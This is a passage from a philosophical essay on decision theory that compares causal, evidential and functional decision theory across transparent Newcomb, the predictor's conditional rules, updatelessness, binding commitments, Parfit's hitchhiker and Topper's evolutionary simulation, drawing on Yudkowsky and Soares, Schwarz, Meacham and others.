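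Now suppose that the predictor responds to the act itself. The graph then needs a route from the decision to the prediction, but it already has an arrow from the prediction to the decision, so adding the route creates a cycle. We need to know what the agent does to find out what is in the box, and vice versa. For a contrarian, this cycle gives the equation P = not-P again.

A graph of this kind defines the probability of a whole course of events by multiplying together the probability of each variable given its parents, the variables with arrows leading into it. If the graph has no cycles, we can choose these conditional probabilities however we like and the product will be a proper probability distribution, but with a cycle like this one, some choices contradict one another.

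A contrarian falsifies the purely statistical claim of 99% accuracy for each act, as well as claims about what depends on what. Suppose it finds the box full in 40 of 100 games. It takes both boxes in those 40 games and one box in the other 60, so the box is never full when it takes one box and never empty when it takes both. Filling the box more or less often doesn't help, because this agent takes one box only when the box is empty.

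The statistical claim fails because we aren't free to stipulate both the agent's policy and the predictor's reliability. The policy fixes how often the agent takes one box when the box is full, and the claim about the predictor fixes how often the box is full when the agent takes one box. Both percentages come from the same set of games.

A milder version of the problem affects agents who are nothing like contrarians. Imagine someone who takes one box in 90% of the games where the box is full and in 50% of the games where it is empty, with nobody able to foresee which games those will be. Over 800 games with 500 full boxes, the results would be:

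| | Box full | Box empty | Predictor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 450 | 150 | 450 of 600, or 75% |
| Agent takes both | 50 | 150 | 150 of 200, or 75% |

Filling more of the boxes raises the predictor's success rate for one-boxing and lowers it for two-boxing, and filling fewer does the opposite. So no predictor can exceed 75% accuracy for both acts with this agent, even though the agent is more likely to take one box when the predictor expects it to. Excluding pure contrarians would still leave some agents for whom no predictor could be 99% accurate for each act.

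This limit does not apply to predictions about policies. MacDermott and colleagues point out that no cycle arises, whatever probabilities we choose for a full box given the policy and for an act given what the agent sees.

### How many rules would work

There are four deterministic policies, and for each one a predictor that knows the agent's policy can either fill the box or leave it empty. The principle therefore allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules, and the predictor can follow any of them. Each rule also treats any two agents with the same policy alike, however they arrived at it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is unfair to reward or punish agents directly for their decision procedures, but not unfair to do so for predictions of their acts.

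Most of the sixteen rules have little to do with Newcomb's problem. If we require the predictor to fill the box for an agent who always one-boxes and leave it empty for an agent who always two-boxes, four rules remain. They differ only in whether the predictor fills the box for agents whose choice depends on what they see.

| The predictor fills the box if and only if the agent would take one box on seeing … | Conformist gets | Contrarian gets |
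|---|---|---|
| a full box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| an empty box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| a full box, and also on seeing an empty box | $1,000 | $0 |
| at least one of the two | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* describes a predictor that considers how the agent would respond to seeing a full box and to seeing an empty one. If the responses would differ, the predictor uses a default. An empty box as the default gives the third row, and a full box gives the fourth.

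The essay also describes a predictor that looks for a consistent prediction. It fills the box if the agent, seeing it full, would take only that box. Otherwise, it leaves the box empty if the agent, seeing it empty, would take both. If neither condition holds, it uses its default. When the default is an empty box, each of the four policies leads to the same box contents as under the full-box rule.

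So a predictor that tries to make its visible prediction come true, with a sensible tie-break and a default, can put the same money in the same boxes as one that follows a conditional rule. The difference is whether we say the predictor was right about the contrarian, since it failed by the unconditional rule but succeeded by the full-box rule.

The same is true of Meacham's stingy predictor, which treats everyone allowed to play as described in the third row. Meacham could have let the contrarians play and left their boxes empty without changing anyone else's winnings. Banning them is necessary only if every prediction has to come true in the ordinary sense.

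### Predictions that nobody gets to check

The full-box rule also has a drawback. Agents see a full box only if the predictor expects them to take one box, so their choices test every prediction of one-boxing but no prediction of two-boxing.

Arbital acknowledges this in a note on the predictor's record. Everyone who has seen a full box has taken only that box, and some people who saw an empty box were indignant. Arbital answers that the predictor has been accurate in the testable cases, so these people are probably wrong about what they would have done had the box been full.

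That inference is weaker than it looks. Suppose 1,000 people play, and 600 of them would take only one box if they saw that it was full. A very cautious predictor fills the box only for the 100 most obvious cases, all of whom take one box, so its record in the testable cases is perfect. But the other 900 people find the box empty, and 500 of them would have taken only that box if it had been full, so if all 900 complain, most of the complaints are justified.

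The complaints aren't good evidence either. Someone who sees an empty box can easily say that they would have left the $1,000 behind if the box had been full. Someone who took both boxes may sincerely believe this and be mistaken.

The organisers would have to break the rule occasionally, because more games played by the same rule would only produce more untested predictions of the same kind. They could write down every prediction, then choose a tenth of the people predicted to take both boxes and give them full boxes anyway. In the example, that would be 90 people, about 50 of whom would take one box, showing that the predictor was wrong about them. This would give a good estimate of how often the predictor leaves a box empty by mistake, though a particular person with an empty box still wouldn't know what they would have done with a full one.

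A trick that Arbital credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota suggests another partial test. Suppose the player has until the end of the day to choose, and resolves to take one box if and only if the S&P 500 rises that day. To predict the player's response to a full box, the predictor must then predict the stock market. A player who sees a full box can buy options that pay off if the index rises. A player who sees an empty box can bet on a fall, but only if they would have made the same resolution on seeing a full box and the index would have moved the same way whatever they bought.

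Yudkowsky and LaSota intended the trick as a way to make money, but it also lets someone with an empty box check part of the prediction. If the index rises, a player who would have kept to the resolution would have taken one box, so the predictor was wrong. The dispute remains, because we still have to take the player's word about the resolution, but anyone can check the rest of the prediction by looking up the index.

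Suppose that a contrarian finds an empty box, takes only that one, and announces that this proves the predictor wrong. Under the unconditional rule, the contrarian is right, because the predictor left the box empty after predicting that the contrarian would take both. Under the full-box rule, the predictor left it empty after predicting that the contrarian would take both if the box were full. That prediction is true, and the contrarian has given up $1,000 without refuting it, since it didn't cover what the contrarian would do on finding the box empty.

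A conformist can mislead us in the opposite way. A conformist would take only one box on finding it full, so under the full-box rule the predictor should fill it. If the predictor mistakenly leaves it empty, the conformist takes both boxes, which makes the prediction look right.

Under the empty-box rule, an agent who took only the empty box would show that the predictor was wrong, because the box would be empty only if the predictor had expected the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. If the box held the million dollars, the prediction could not be tested, because no choice the agent made could show what they would have done had it been empty.

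Under the full-box rule, a constant one-boxer whose box the predictor has wrongly left empty takes only the empty box, just as a contrarian would. An onlooker who sees this can't tell whether the predictor correctly identified a contrarian or made a mistake about a one-boxer. Which is more likely depends on how common contrarians are. Suppose the players include 500 constant one-boxers and 10 contrarians, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group. About 5 one-boxers and 10 contrarians will take only an empty box, so the predictor will have been right about two-thirds of them. If there were only one contrarian, it would have been wrong about roughly five in six.

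## Transparent Newcomb: whether to leave the thousand dollars

Suppose the second box is full. The predictor was following the full-box rule, so it expected the agent to take only that box on seeing the million. The agent can do that and get $1,000,000, or take both boxes and get $1,001,000. The agent cares only about money and will never play again. Yudkowsky and Soares would leave the thousand, but they acknowledge that it is more common to think a rational agent takes it.

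### Reasoning in front of a full box

Followers of CDT and EDT both take the extra thousand when they can see the million. A follower of EDT would take only the second box if it were opaque, because that choice would be evidence that the million was inside, but here the agent can already see the money. Both agents assume they are not copies that the predictor is running to make its forecast. An agent unsure of this would have a further reason to take one box.

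Yudkowsky and Soares call their follower of FDT Fiona. She regards her present thoughts as a procedure whose input is the sight of a full box, and she knows that the predictor worked out the procedure's output before deciding whether to fill the box. If the output is "take one box", the box is probably full and she gets a million dollars, but if the output is "take both", the box is probably empty. Fiona believes the box in front of her is full, but when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a game in which she would probably have seen an empty one.

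Her calculation includes a number q, the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw the second one empty. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, her two possible responses to a full box are worth:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

The first is larger by at least $979,010, whatever q is. Setting q to 1 or 0 gives the four averages from the previous section, which we can match to theories.

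| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Average winnings | Whose policy it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | both | $990,010 | followers of FDT and other updateless theories |
| one | one | $990,000 | nobody's, among these theories |
| both | both | $11,000 | followers of CDT and EDT |
| both | one | $10,010 | nobody's (the contrarian) |

So Fiona has no objection in principle to taking the thousand. If the predictor makes a mistake and she finds the box empty, she takes both boxes. The predictor only needs to be more than about 50.03% accurate for her policy to have a higher average payoff than always two-boxing.

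### Why updatelessness decides the case

FDT combines logical dependence with updatelessness. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two by constructing six theories. In each theory, the agent relates its choice to the rest of the world through evidence, causation or logical dependence, and either conditions on its observations ("updateful") or doesn't ("updateless"). The last column of their results is for a prisoner's dilemma against an agent with the same source code.

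| Theory | Opaque Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both | cooperate |
| CDT | both | both | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the transparent column, agents take both boxes under all three updateful theories and only one under all three updateless theories. Whether a theory uses evidential, causal or logical dependence makes no difference here. The other two columns divide the theories differently, so someone could accept FDT's account of dependence and still take the thousand dollars.

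The agent must stop conditioning on what it sees, as well as choose a policy instead of an act. If it still conditions on the box being full, the best policy is to take both boxes, because that yields $1,001,000. MacDermott and colleagues stress the need to stop conditioning, which is why they prefer the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

The causal version also assumes that the agent could have committed itself before the predictor made the forecast. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains that a follower of updateless CDT acts as it would have committed itself to act before the predictor read its source code, when a commitment could still cause the predictor to fill the box. Meacham imagines a predictor who made the forecast before the agent was born. No commitment by the agent could have caused that forecast, so the causal reason for leaving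 the thousand disappears, while the evidential and logical reasons remain.

### The argument from winnings

Suppose 1,000 players would take both boxes whatever they saw, and another 1,000 would take only the second box if it were full and both if it were empty. The predictor correctly predicts 99% of the players in each group.

| | See a full box | See an empty box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would take both | 10 players, $1,001,000 each | 990 players, $1,000 each | $11,000 |
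| Would take one if full | 990 players, $1,000,000 each | 10 players, $1,000 each | $990,010 |

On average, the one-boxers won about ninety times as much as the two-boxers. But among players who saw a full box, the two-boxers won $1,000 more, and players who saw an empty box all won the same amount. The dispute about winnings is over which comparison shows who chose well.

Followers of EDT had been asking followers of CDT why, if they were so smart, they weren't rich. Gibbard and Harper introduced glass boxes to challenge this argument. With glass boxes, followers of EDT are poor too, so if poverty shows that someone is irrational, they are irrational as well. Gibbard and Harper concluded instead that if a good predictor rewards irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". David Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, preferred to say "pre-rewarded", since the irrational act doesn't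 cause the reward. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, calls people who leave the thousand "insane" and says that their predictable wealth is hardly an argument that they are more rational than anyone else.

Meacham finds this unsatisfying as a defence of CDT. Someone who already thinks two-boxing is rational can use it to explain consistently why one-boxers end up richer, but it gives nobody else a reason to agree.

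Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards people for the act it predicts, whatever decision procedure they use to choose it. By contrast, a predictor that pays only people who always choose the alphabetically first act is rewarding a decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it, and they know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

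The definition is less neutral than it looks. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks what "depends" means. A follower of CDT will say that the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control, so Newcomb's problem isn't fair. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a counterexample to the informal definition, a game in which someone keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes every player who does what the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, even though the punishment depends only on the player's act.

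Followers of EDT are in an awkward position here, because they cite their winnings in the opaque problem as support for their theory but end up poor in the transparent one. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, state the original challenge as the claim that people can know in advance that the acts EDT favours will have the better return. Arntzenius had answered with the baseball bets described in the previous section. A follower of EDT always backs the Red Sox after hearing the announcement, because a winning bet on the Red Sox pays more than one on the Yankees and a losing bet costs less. The Yankees usually win, so this bettor expects to lose $7 over ten games. A follower of CDT ignores the announcements, backs the Yankees and expects to gain $7.

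In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a later essay on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz reports Ahmed's answer that an outcome counts as foreseeable only if the agent can foresee it from the evidence it has when it chooses. An agent looking at an empty box can see that, whatever it does, it won't get a million, so not getting the million doesn't count against its choice. This answer protects EDT in both cases. But Schwarz objects that it assumes EDT, because it judges a rule by its expected payoff given the agent's evidence and act.

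Schwarz thinks comparing winnings is useful only among people who faced the same choice. Suppose he gives a dinner at which known followers of CDT order from a five-star menu and known followers of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group will eat better, but that isn't evidence that they ordered more sensibly. Ahmed counts two people as facing the same choice if they have the same information. Schwarz requires that everything outside their control be the same, including the contents of the box. Defenders of FDT have to count a player with a full box and a player with an empty one as facing the same choice. Schwarz admits he can't justify his own standard without begging the question, and thinks the others can't justify theirs either.

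Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. The two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue concludes that the sign of rationality is creating wealth, not having it. In the table above, both ideas give the most credit to the ten two-boxers who found a full box and also took the $1,000. The 990 one-boxers had a better opportunity than most two-boxers, but they took $1,000 less than they could have. A defender of FDT will answer that they had the opportunity only because they were going to leave the thousand, so the dispute is again about what to hold fixed.

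Anyone who builds an agent to play this game and is paid from its winnings should build one that leaves the thousand, because such agents win more. Schwarz accepts that an engineer should consider how an agent's design affects its winnings, but he denies that the best design for an agent must also be the best account of how to choose.

### Dominance with the money in view

One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. The two-boxer has to consider two cases in the opaque problem, a full box and an empty one, but only one case in the transparent problem, because the agent can see whether the box is full.

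Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the two-boxer has chosen to hold the prediction fixed while changing the act, which they compare to imagining that a working calculator gives the wrong sum. If we instead hold fixed the match between prediction and act, one-boxing dominates. They conclude that each theory has its own dominance principle, so no such principle can settle which theory is right.

This is harder to accept when the box is transparent. In the opaque problem, Fiona can imagine that the box would be empty if she took both, without contradicting anything she has seen. Here she has to imagine this about a box she can see is full. Schwarz makes the point with an agent who sees an empty box. "If the agent took only the empty box, it would get nothing" is true, and how one-boxers usually fare doesn't change what that sentence means in English.

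He suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares stop making claims about what would happen if the agent took one box, and instead say that the agent ought to compare what would happen if FDT recommended one act or the other. Fiona can then agree that she would walk out with $1,001,000 if she took both boxes. She just doesn't think that comparing what she would get from each act should decide what she does, and a two-boxer can't see what else should decide it.

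### Binding oneself in advance

Before the predictor makes its forecast, followers of CDT and EDT would both like to commit to leaving the thousand if the box is full. An agent could do this by giving a friend $1,001 to keep if the agent takes both boxes after seeing a full one. Taking the thousand would then leave the agent a dollar worse off. Such a commitment is worth up to $979,010, the difference between the averages in the table above.

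Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had. The agent then wins the same amount without needing the friend.

This argument has a gap. With a $1,001 deposit at stake, a follower of CDT leaves the thousand because taking it would cost more than it brings in. Without the deposit, they no longer have that reason. Once the predictor has filled the boxes but before anyone looks, a follower of EDT would still pay to be bound to leave the thousand, because being bound is evidence that the box is full. A follower of CDT would refuse to be bound even for free, since it could only cost them $1,000. So CDT supports arranging to leave the thousand before the boxes are filled, but not choosing to leave it later.

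Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that it doesn't count against a theory if its followers need such devices, because rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations. Meacham calls this the Binding Principle and rejects it. Telling people who face disaster that they would be fine if they could bind themselves only describes a situation they aren't in. The need for binding would be an excuse if no rule could avoid the disaster without it, but some rules can.

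Under Meacham's committal decision theory, an agent follows a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. A problem includes the agent's beliefs at that point. The agent ranks these strategies using its initial beliefs and values, then does what the best one prescribes for its current beliefs. That strategy can prescribe different acts for a full box and an empty one, but seeing what is in the box doesn't change which strategy is best.

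Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of resolute choice is more modest. A resolute agent makes a plan and later carries it out because it made the plan, even if it would choose differently starting afresh. David Gauthier and Michael Bratman proposed related views, and Meacham notes that all three require the agent to have actually committed itself earlier. If the agent knew about the game in advance, a resolute chooser and a committal chooser can both leave the thousand. But if the agent first hears of the game when it sees the boxes, the resolute chooser has no plan to carry out, so nothing stops it from taking both, and a good predictor will have left its box empty. The committal chooser still leaves the thousand, because it would have bound itself if it had had the chance.

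This makes the agent's initial beliefs very important, and Meacham leaves open what they are. They might be the first beliefs the agent ever had, or those it ought to have had with no evidence at all. The choice can change which policy is better. Suppose the agent began by thinking it equally likely that it would meet Newcomb's predictor or an infallible mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in transparent Newcomb. Compared with taking both boxes, a policy of leaving the thousand gains $979,010 with the predictor and loses $1,000,000 with the mind reader. Taking both boxes is therefore the better policy given those beliefs, and the agent would have to follow it even after learning that it had met the predictor and that the mind reader didn't exist.

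Meacham also admits that the rule has some counterintuitive results. Under the rule, an alcoholic who enjoys the company at a bar should go, even if she expects to drink once there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. Another result he lists is that the rule's evidential version leads to one-boxing with glass boxes.

### Paying not to look

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, since it can always ignore what it learns. An EDT agent violates this principle. It takes one box when blindfolded and averages $990,000, but it averages only $11,000 when it can see the boxes, so it would pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold.

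The calculation assumes that the predictor forecasts what the agent will do while blindfolded. But read literally, the full-box rule concerns what the agent would do on seeing a full box. A follower of EDT would then take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the box empty and the blindfold doesn't help.

Arntzenius, who opposes one-boxing, makes a similar complaint about EDT. In his version the boxes hold $1 and possibly $10, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Before looking, an agent who follows EDT values one box at $9 and both at $2. After looking, the agent values both boxes at $1 more than one, whatever they contain, and knew beforehand that this would happen. Arntzenius thinks that evidence shouldn't change our preferences in a way we can foresee. If a friend who shared our beliefs and values had looked inside and could only tell us what to choose, we ought to follow the advice,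 and we already know the friend would tell us to take both.

A follower of CDT wants both boxes before and after looking, so it doesn't need the blindfold. The argument from information therefore counts against EDT but gives a follower of CDT no reason to leave the thousand dollars. An updateless agent doesn't mind looking either, because looking earns it the extra $10 on average.

### Schwarz's objections to FDT

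Schwarz considers FDT's advice in cases like this one "insane", but says this isn't much of an objection, since FDT's defenders find the opposite advice irrational. He also raises objections that don't depend on the reader's intuitions about transparent boxes.

One objection is that FDT requires the agent to suppose something mathematically impossible. FDT is a fixed mathematical procedure, so if it outputs "one box" here, it could not have output "both". In ordinary mathematics anything follows from an impossibility, so if FDT recommended two boxes, the second box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved statements that may turn out to be impossible, and that people can generally work out how a predictor would respond to them. This gives some hope that a theory of such suppositions can be found,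 but doesn't provide one. Schwarz also asks whether, when we suppose that FDT gives a different answer to one problem, we should suppose that its answers to other problems stay the same. If those answers can change too, an agent might choose an act in this problem because of benefits in another.

In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is wondering whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant staying childless, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT he should have children, and he has a worse life than a follower of CDT would. One reader of Schwarz's essay objected that the case is inconsistent if every generation follows FDT and reasons identically. Schwarz answered that he meant the link between father and son to be only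 probable.

Both objections are serious for FDT, but neither shows that an agent should take the thousand. An agent following updateless CDT also leaves it, without supposing anything mathematically impossible. That agent would ignore the father's choice, because a son's policy can't cause it. Updateless EDT avoids impossible suppositions too, because it needs only the observed correlations between agents' policies and what happens to them. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Schwarz himself asks why Yudkowsky and Soares don't have the agent suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box here, which is an ordinary claim that could be true or false.

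Schwarz also proposes getting some of FDT's benefits by changing what agents want instead of how they choose. A follower of CDT who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and one with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Schwarz says the agent he would build would still take both glass boxes, but he doesn't mind because such games practically never occur.

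### A good policy and an irrational act

A middle position is that leaving the thousand is the best policy to have, but that actually leaving it is irrational. Parfit (2001) defends this kind of distinction against Gauthier in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. In his example, two people on a desert island can read each other's dispositions. One has a bomb and, hoping to enslave the other, becomes disposed always to carry out threats. It may then be in the other's interest to become disposed always to ignore threats. Parfit denies that this makes it rational to ignore them, because if a threat came anyway, ignoring it would set off the bomb.

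The separation seems natural on the island because the disposition works by making threats pointless, so the person who has it may never have to act on it. In transparent Newcomb, the agent gets the million by acting on the disposition, finding a full box and leaving the thousand, and this happens in 99 games out of 100. Anyone who holds the middle view must therefore say that the agent was wise to have the policy but acted irrationally almost every time it paid.

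Some followers of CDT accept a similar split over time. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce think it can be rational to bind oneself now against a choice that will be rational later. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather not call a theory correct if it advises its followers to stop using it as soon as possible. They add that a two-boxer who loves his daughter should hope that she never adopts his view.

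An agent that leaves the thousand gives up $1,000 that it can see, in a game it will never play again, and gains nothing by doing so. No argument about policies changes this. The agent can reply that agents who leave the thousand usually find a million in the box. A two-boxer can agree and still ask why that is a reason to leave the thousand now, when the million is already in view.

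## Parfit's hitchhiker: a prediction seen only when it is favourable

Yudkowsky and Soares think that leaving $1,000 in a glass box is the same choice as paying $1,000 to a stranger who has just saved your life but has no way of collecting the money. Many people consider the first foolish but not the second.

### A ride out of the desert

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and promises a great reward for a lift home, to be paid on arrival. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he would break his promise. The stranger can see this, and Parfit is left in the desert for the night.

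Parfit wanted a case in which a self-interested person does badly without making a mistake. The hitchhiker would have been better off if he had been trustworthy, and Parfit thought a theory of rational self-interest should imply that he ought to become trustworthy if he can. But Parfit didn't conclude that paying is rational, just as he later denied that it is rational to ignore a threat on the desert island.

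Parfit thought the hitchhiker couldn't decide, while still in the desert, to keep his promise. The hitchhiker knows that he won't pay, and nobody can decide to do what they know they won't do.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) isolates this difficulty. A billionaire will give you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You would get the money hours before the time to drink, and you are free to change your mind. Kavka thought a rational person would foresee having no reason to drink, and so couldn't form the intention. David Gauthier thought a rational person could form it and should then drink. The puzzle differs from Parfit's hitchhiker in that the billionaire is paying for an intention, while the driver wants the money. If you sincerely intend to drink, the billionaire is right about you at midnight even if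 you later change your mind, but the driver's prediction is false if a passenger who sincerely intended to pay later decides not to.

Later versions raise the stakes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the traveller will die without a lift, which is equivalent to losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town and can detect lies with 99% accuracy. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky (2016) makes the driver Paul Ekman, a psychologist and expert on facial expressions. Ekman asks whether the traveller has really thought through what they will do in town, and watches their face as they answer. This driver is trying to avoid an unpaid trip, whereas Newcomb's predictor has no obvious reason to hand out millions.

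Suppose the driver is right about 99% of the people who would pay and 99% of those who wouldn't. Their average losses are:

- payers: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- non-payers: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

If the driver's accuracy is p, payers lose p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000 on average, and non-payers lose p × $1,000,000. Payers lose less if p is above 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03%. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) uses a driver who is right 70% of the time, which gives average losses of $300,700 for payers and $700,000 for non-payers.

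Payers do better on average even if the driver is bad at spotting non-payers. If she rescues 99% of payers and 98% of non-payers, payers lose an average of $10,990 and non-payers lose an average of $20,000. The extra percentage point of survival is worth $10,000, about ten times what payers spend on average.

Once they reach town, followers of FDT pay, but followers of CDT and EDT refuse, for the same reasons that they take both boxes after seeing a full one. In the desert they can foresee that they will refuse, so the driver leaves nearly all of them behind.

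Yudkowsky adds that an agent needn't be updateless to pay. It can ask what would have happened if its algorithm had returned "refuse" in town, and conclude that it would have died in the desert. But this agent is updateless in MacDermott and colleagues' sense, because it supposes that it died in the desert while standing in town, and so doesn't hold fixed what it can see. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore compatible with the comparison of six theories in the previous section, where an updateful version of FDT took both glass boxes.

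### What arriving in town reveals

The traveller can infer the driver's prediction from what she does, because she takes the traveller to town if she expects payment and drives away alone if she doesn't. Only a traveller who reaches town can choose whether to pay, since one left in the desert can't get cash and the driver has gone.

A policy in this case therefore specifies only whether the traveller pays or refuses in town. A contrarian would have to refuse if the driver expected payment and pay if she didn't, but the second is impossible because she leaves the traveller in the desert when she doesn't expect payment.

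| Policy | Driver predicts "will pay" and takes the traveller to town | Driver predicts "won't pay" and drives off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in town | traveller pays, prediction true | no payment, prediction true |
| Refuse in town | traveller refuses, prediction false | no payment, prediction true |

If the prediction is a forecast of what will actually happen, "won't pay" always comes true, because the driver makes it true by leaving the hitchhiker behind. A driver who cared only about accuracy could therefore abandon everyone and never be wrong. Whether or not the hitchhiker would pay once rescued, at least one prediction is consistent, so the contradiction that a contrarian creates can't arise. If the hitchhiker would pay, both predictions are consistent, as they are for the conformist in transparent Newcomb.

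Hitchhikers who would pay once in town need a driver who predicts what they would do if she took them there. She can follow this conditional rule too, by taking those who would pay and leaving those who wouldn't.

She has a reason to do so because she earns nothing by abandoning everyone. If the trip costs her $100, she profits on average from any passenger with more than a 10% chance of paying. If it costs $900, she needs to be more than 90% sure. How often she rescues payers and non-payers therefore depends on her costs as well as her skill at reading faces. Like the predictor who leaves a glass box empty, she never learns whether she misjudged the people she leaves behind.

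### Comparing the desert with the glass boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares call paying the driver "precisely equivalent" to taking one box in transparent Newcomb. We can test this by adding $1,001,000 to each of the traveller's outcomes, which doesn't change the differences between them.

| Traveller's outcome | Payoff | Payoff plus $1,001,000 | Same payoff in transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued, pays | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | full box, takes one |
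| Rescued, refuses | $0 | $1,001,000 | full box, takes both |
| Left in the desert | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 | empty box, takes both |
| (none) | | $0 | empty box, takes one |

The payoffs match exactly, and so do the averages. A loss of $10,990 becomes a gain of $990,010, which is the conformist's average under the full-box rule, and a loss of $990,000 becomes a gain of $11,000, which is the constant two-boxer's.

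The hitchhiker's problem is therefore transparent Newcomb under the full-box rule, without the option of taking only the empty box. Hardly anyone wants that option, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the choice the traveller faces in town. But removing it makes a great difference to the predictor, because the option allows an agent to be a contrarian, for whom the unconditional rule fails. Without it, the traveller has only two policies, and the driver can follow either rule.

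Some philosophers want to pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the descriptions of the two cases influence them. One story emphasises money in a box and the other dying in a desert, and refusing to pay the driver betrays someone who saved your life. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions this sensitive to presentation deserve little trust. By the same reasoning, the intuition that we should pay is weak support for leaving money in a box. If we want to pay because we promised to or because we are grateful, that reason doesn't apply to a box. Yudkowsky stipulates that the traveller is purely selfish, but readers may find it hard to ignore the promise.

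Timing gives a better reason to treat the cases differently. The traveller knows the stakes before the driver decides, and the traveller's disposition shows in their face and so helps cause the rescue. A resolute chooser can therefore plan to pay and then do it, but in transparent Newcomb the chooser may have had no chance to make a plan. Someone who believes in keeping to plans, but not in updatelessness, can consistently pay the driver and take both boxes in transparent Newcomb.

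### A population of payers

Topper also regards the two problems as equivalent. He ran a simulation of transparent Newcomb and invites readers to imagine it as the hitchhiker's case. He began with 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT. In each generation, every agent played 100 rounds against a predictor with 99% accuracy, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000. Agents that won more were more likely to reproduce, and those that won less were more likely to die. This replaced 1% of the population each generation, and another 0.1% switched to a random type.

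FDT took over quickly. Even when Topper started with only followers of CDT, the population reached the same state after 200 generations. FDT spread this fast because its followers earn much more. A follower of FDT averages 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 a round, and a follower of CDT averages 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100.

Topper then did six runs of 500 generations with random prizes and a random accuracy between 50% and 100%. FDT came to dominate in three of them, the lowest accuracy among these being 68.9%.

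CDT did not necessarily win the other three runs. Leaving the small prize has the higher average payoff only if the small prize is less than 2 − 1/p times the large one, where p is the predictor's accuracy. At 68.9% accuracy, it must be less than about 55% of the large prize. Otherwise, followers of FDT also take both boxes, and the two types play identically. Random prizes and accuracies of this kind meet the condition about 61% of the time, so we should expect roughly three runs out of six.

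Simulations like this are unlikely to reduce the disagreement about what it means to be rational, though Topper hopes they can. The payoffs determine the result before anyone runs the program, and followers of CDT already accept that agents who leave the small prize win more.

The simulation also keeps the predictor's accuracy constant, whatever the agents do. In a real population, non-payers who looked honest would get more lifts and have more children, so looking honest would become weaker evidence of honesty. Topper mentions the hypothesis that human intelligence evolved partly through competition to detect and conceal lies, but his non-payers can't get better at lying. With the desert payoffs, non-payers would have to reduce the driver's accuracy to about 50.03% to remove the payers' advantage.

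### A driver who is never wrong

A perfect driver never takes a non-payer to town, so it is hard to say what it means that he would refuse to pay there. Chris Leong sets out the problem in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*. The description of the case implies that everyone who reaches town pays. If we add that a never-payer has reached town, we have a contradiction. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so we can prove both that he would refuse and that he would pay. To make her prediction, the driver has to determine what he would do in town, so we haven't fully described the game until we can answer that question.

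We could let the driver make a mistake very occasionally. Leong imagines drawing a random number from 1 to 10,000. If it is 1, the driver takes the traveller regardless of her prediction, and otherwise she predicts perfectly. Even if the number is 120, we can ask what the never-payer would have done if it had been 1. The average losses hardly change, with payers losing $1,000 and non-payers losing $999,900.

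Leong worries about this repair because an agent may want to treat a perfect driver differently from a nearly perfect one. Suppose someone pays only drivers who never make mistakes. This person would refuse to pay after a lift from a fallible driver. A perfect driver who based her prediction on that refusal would abandon someone who would have paid her.

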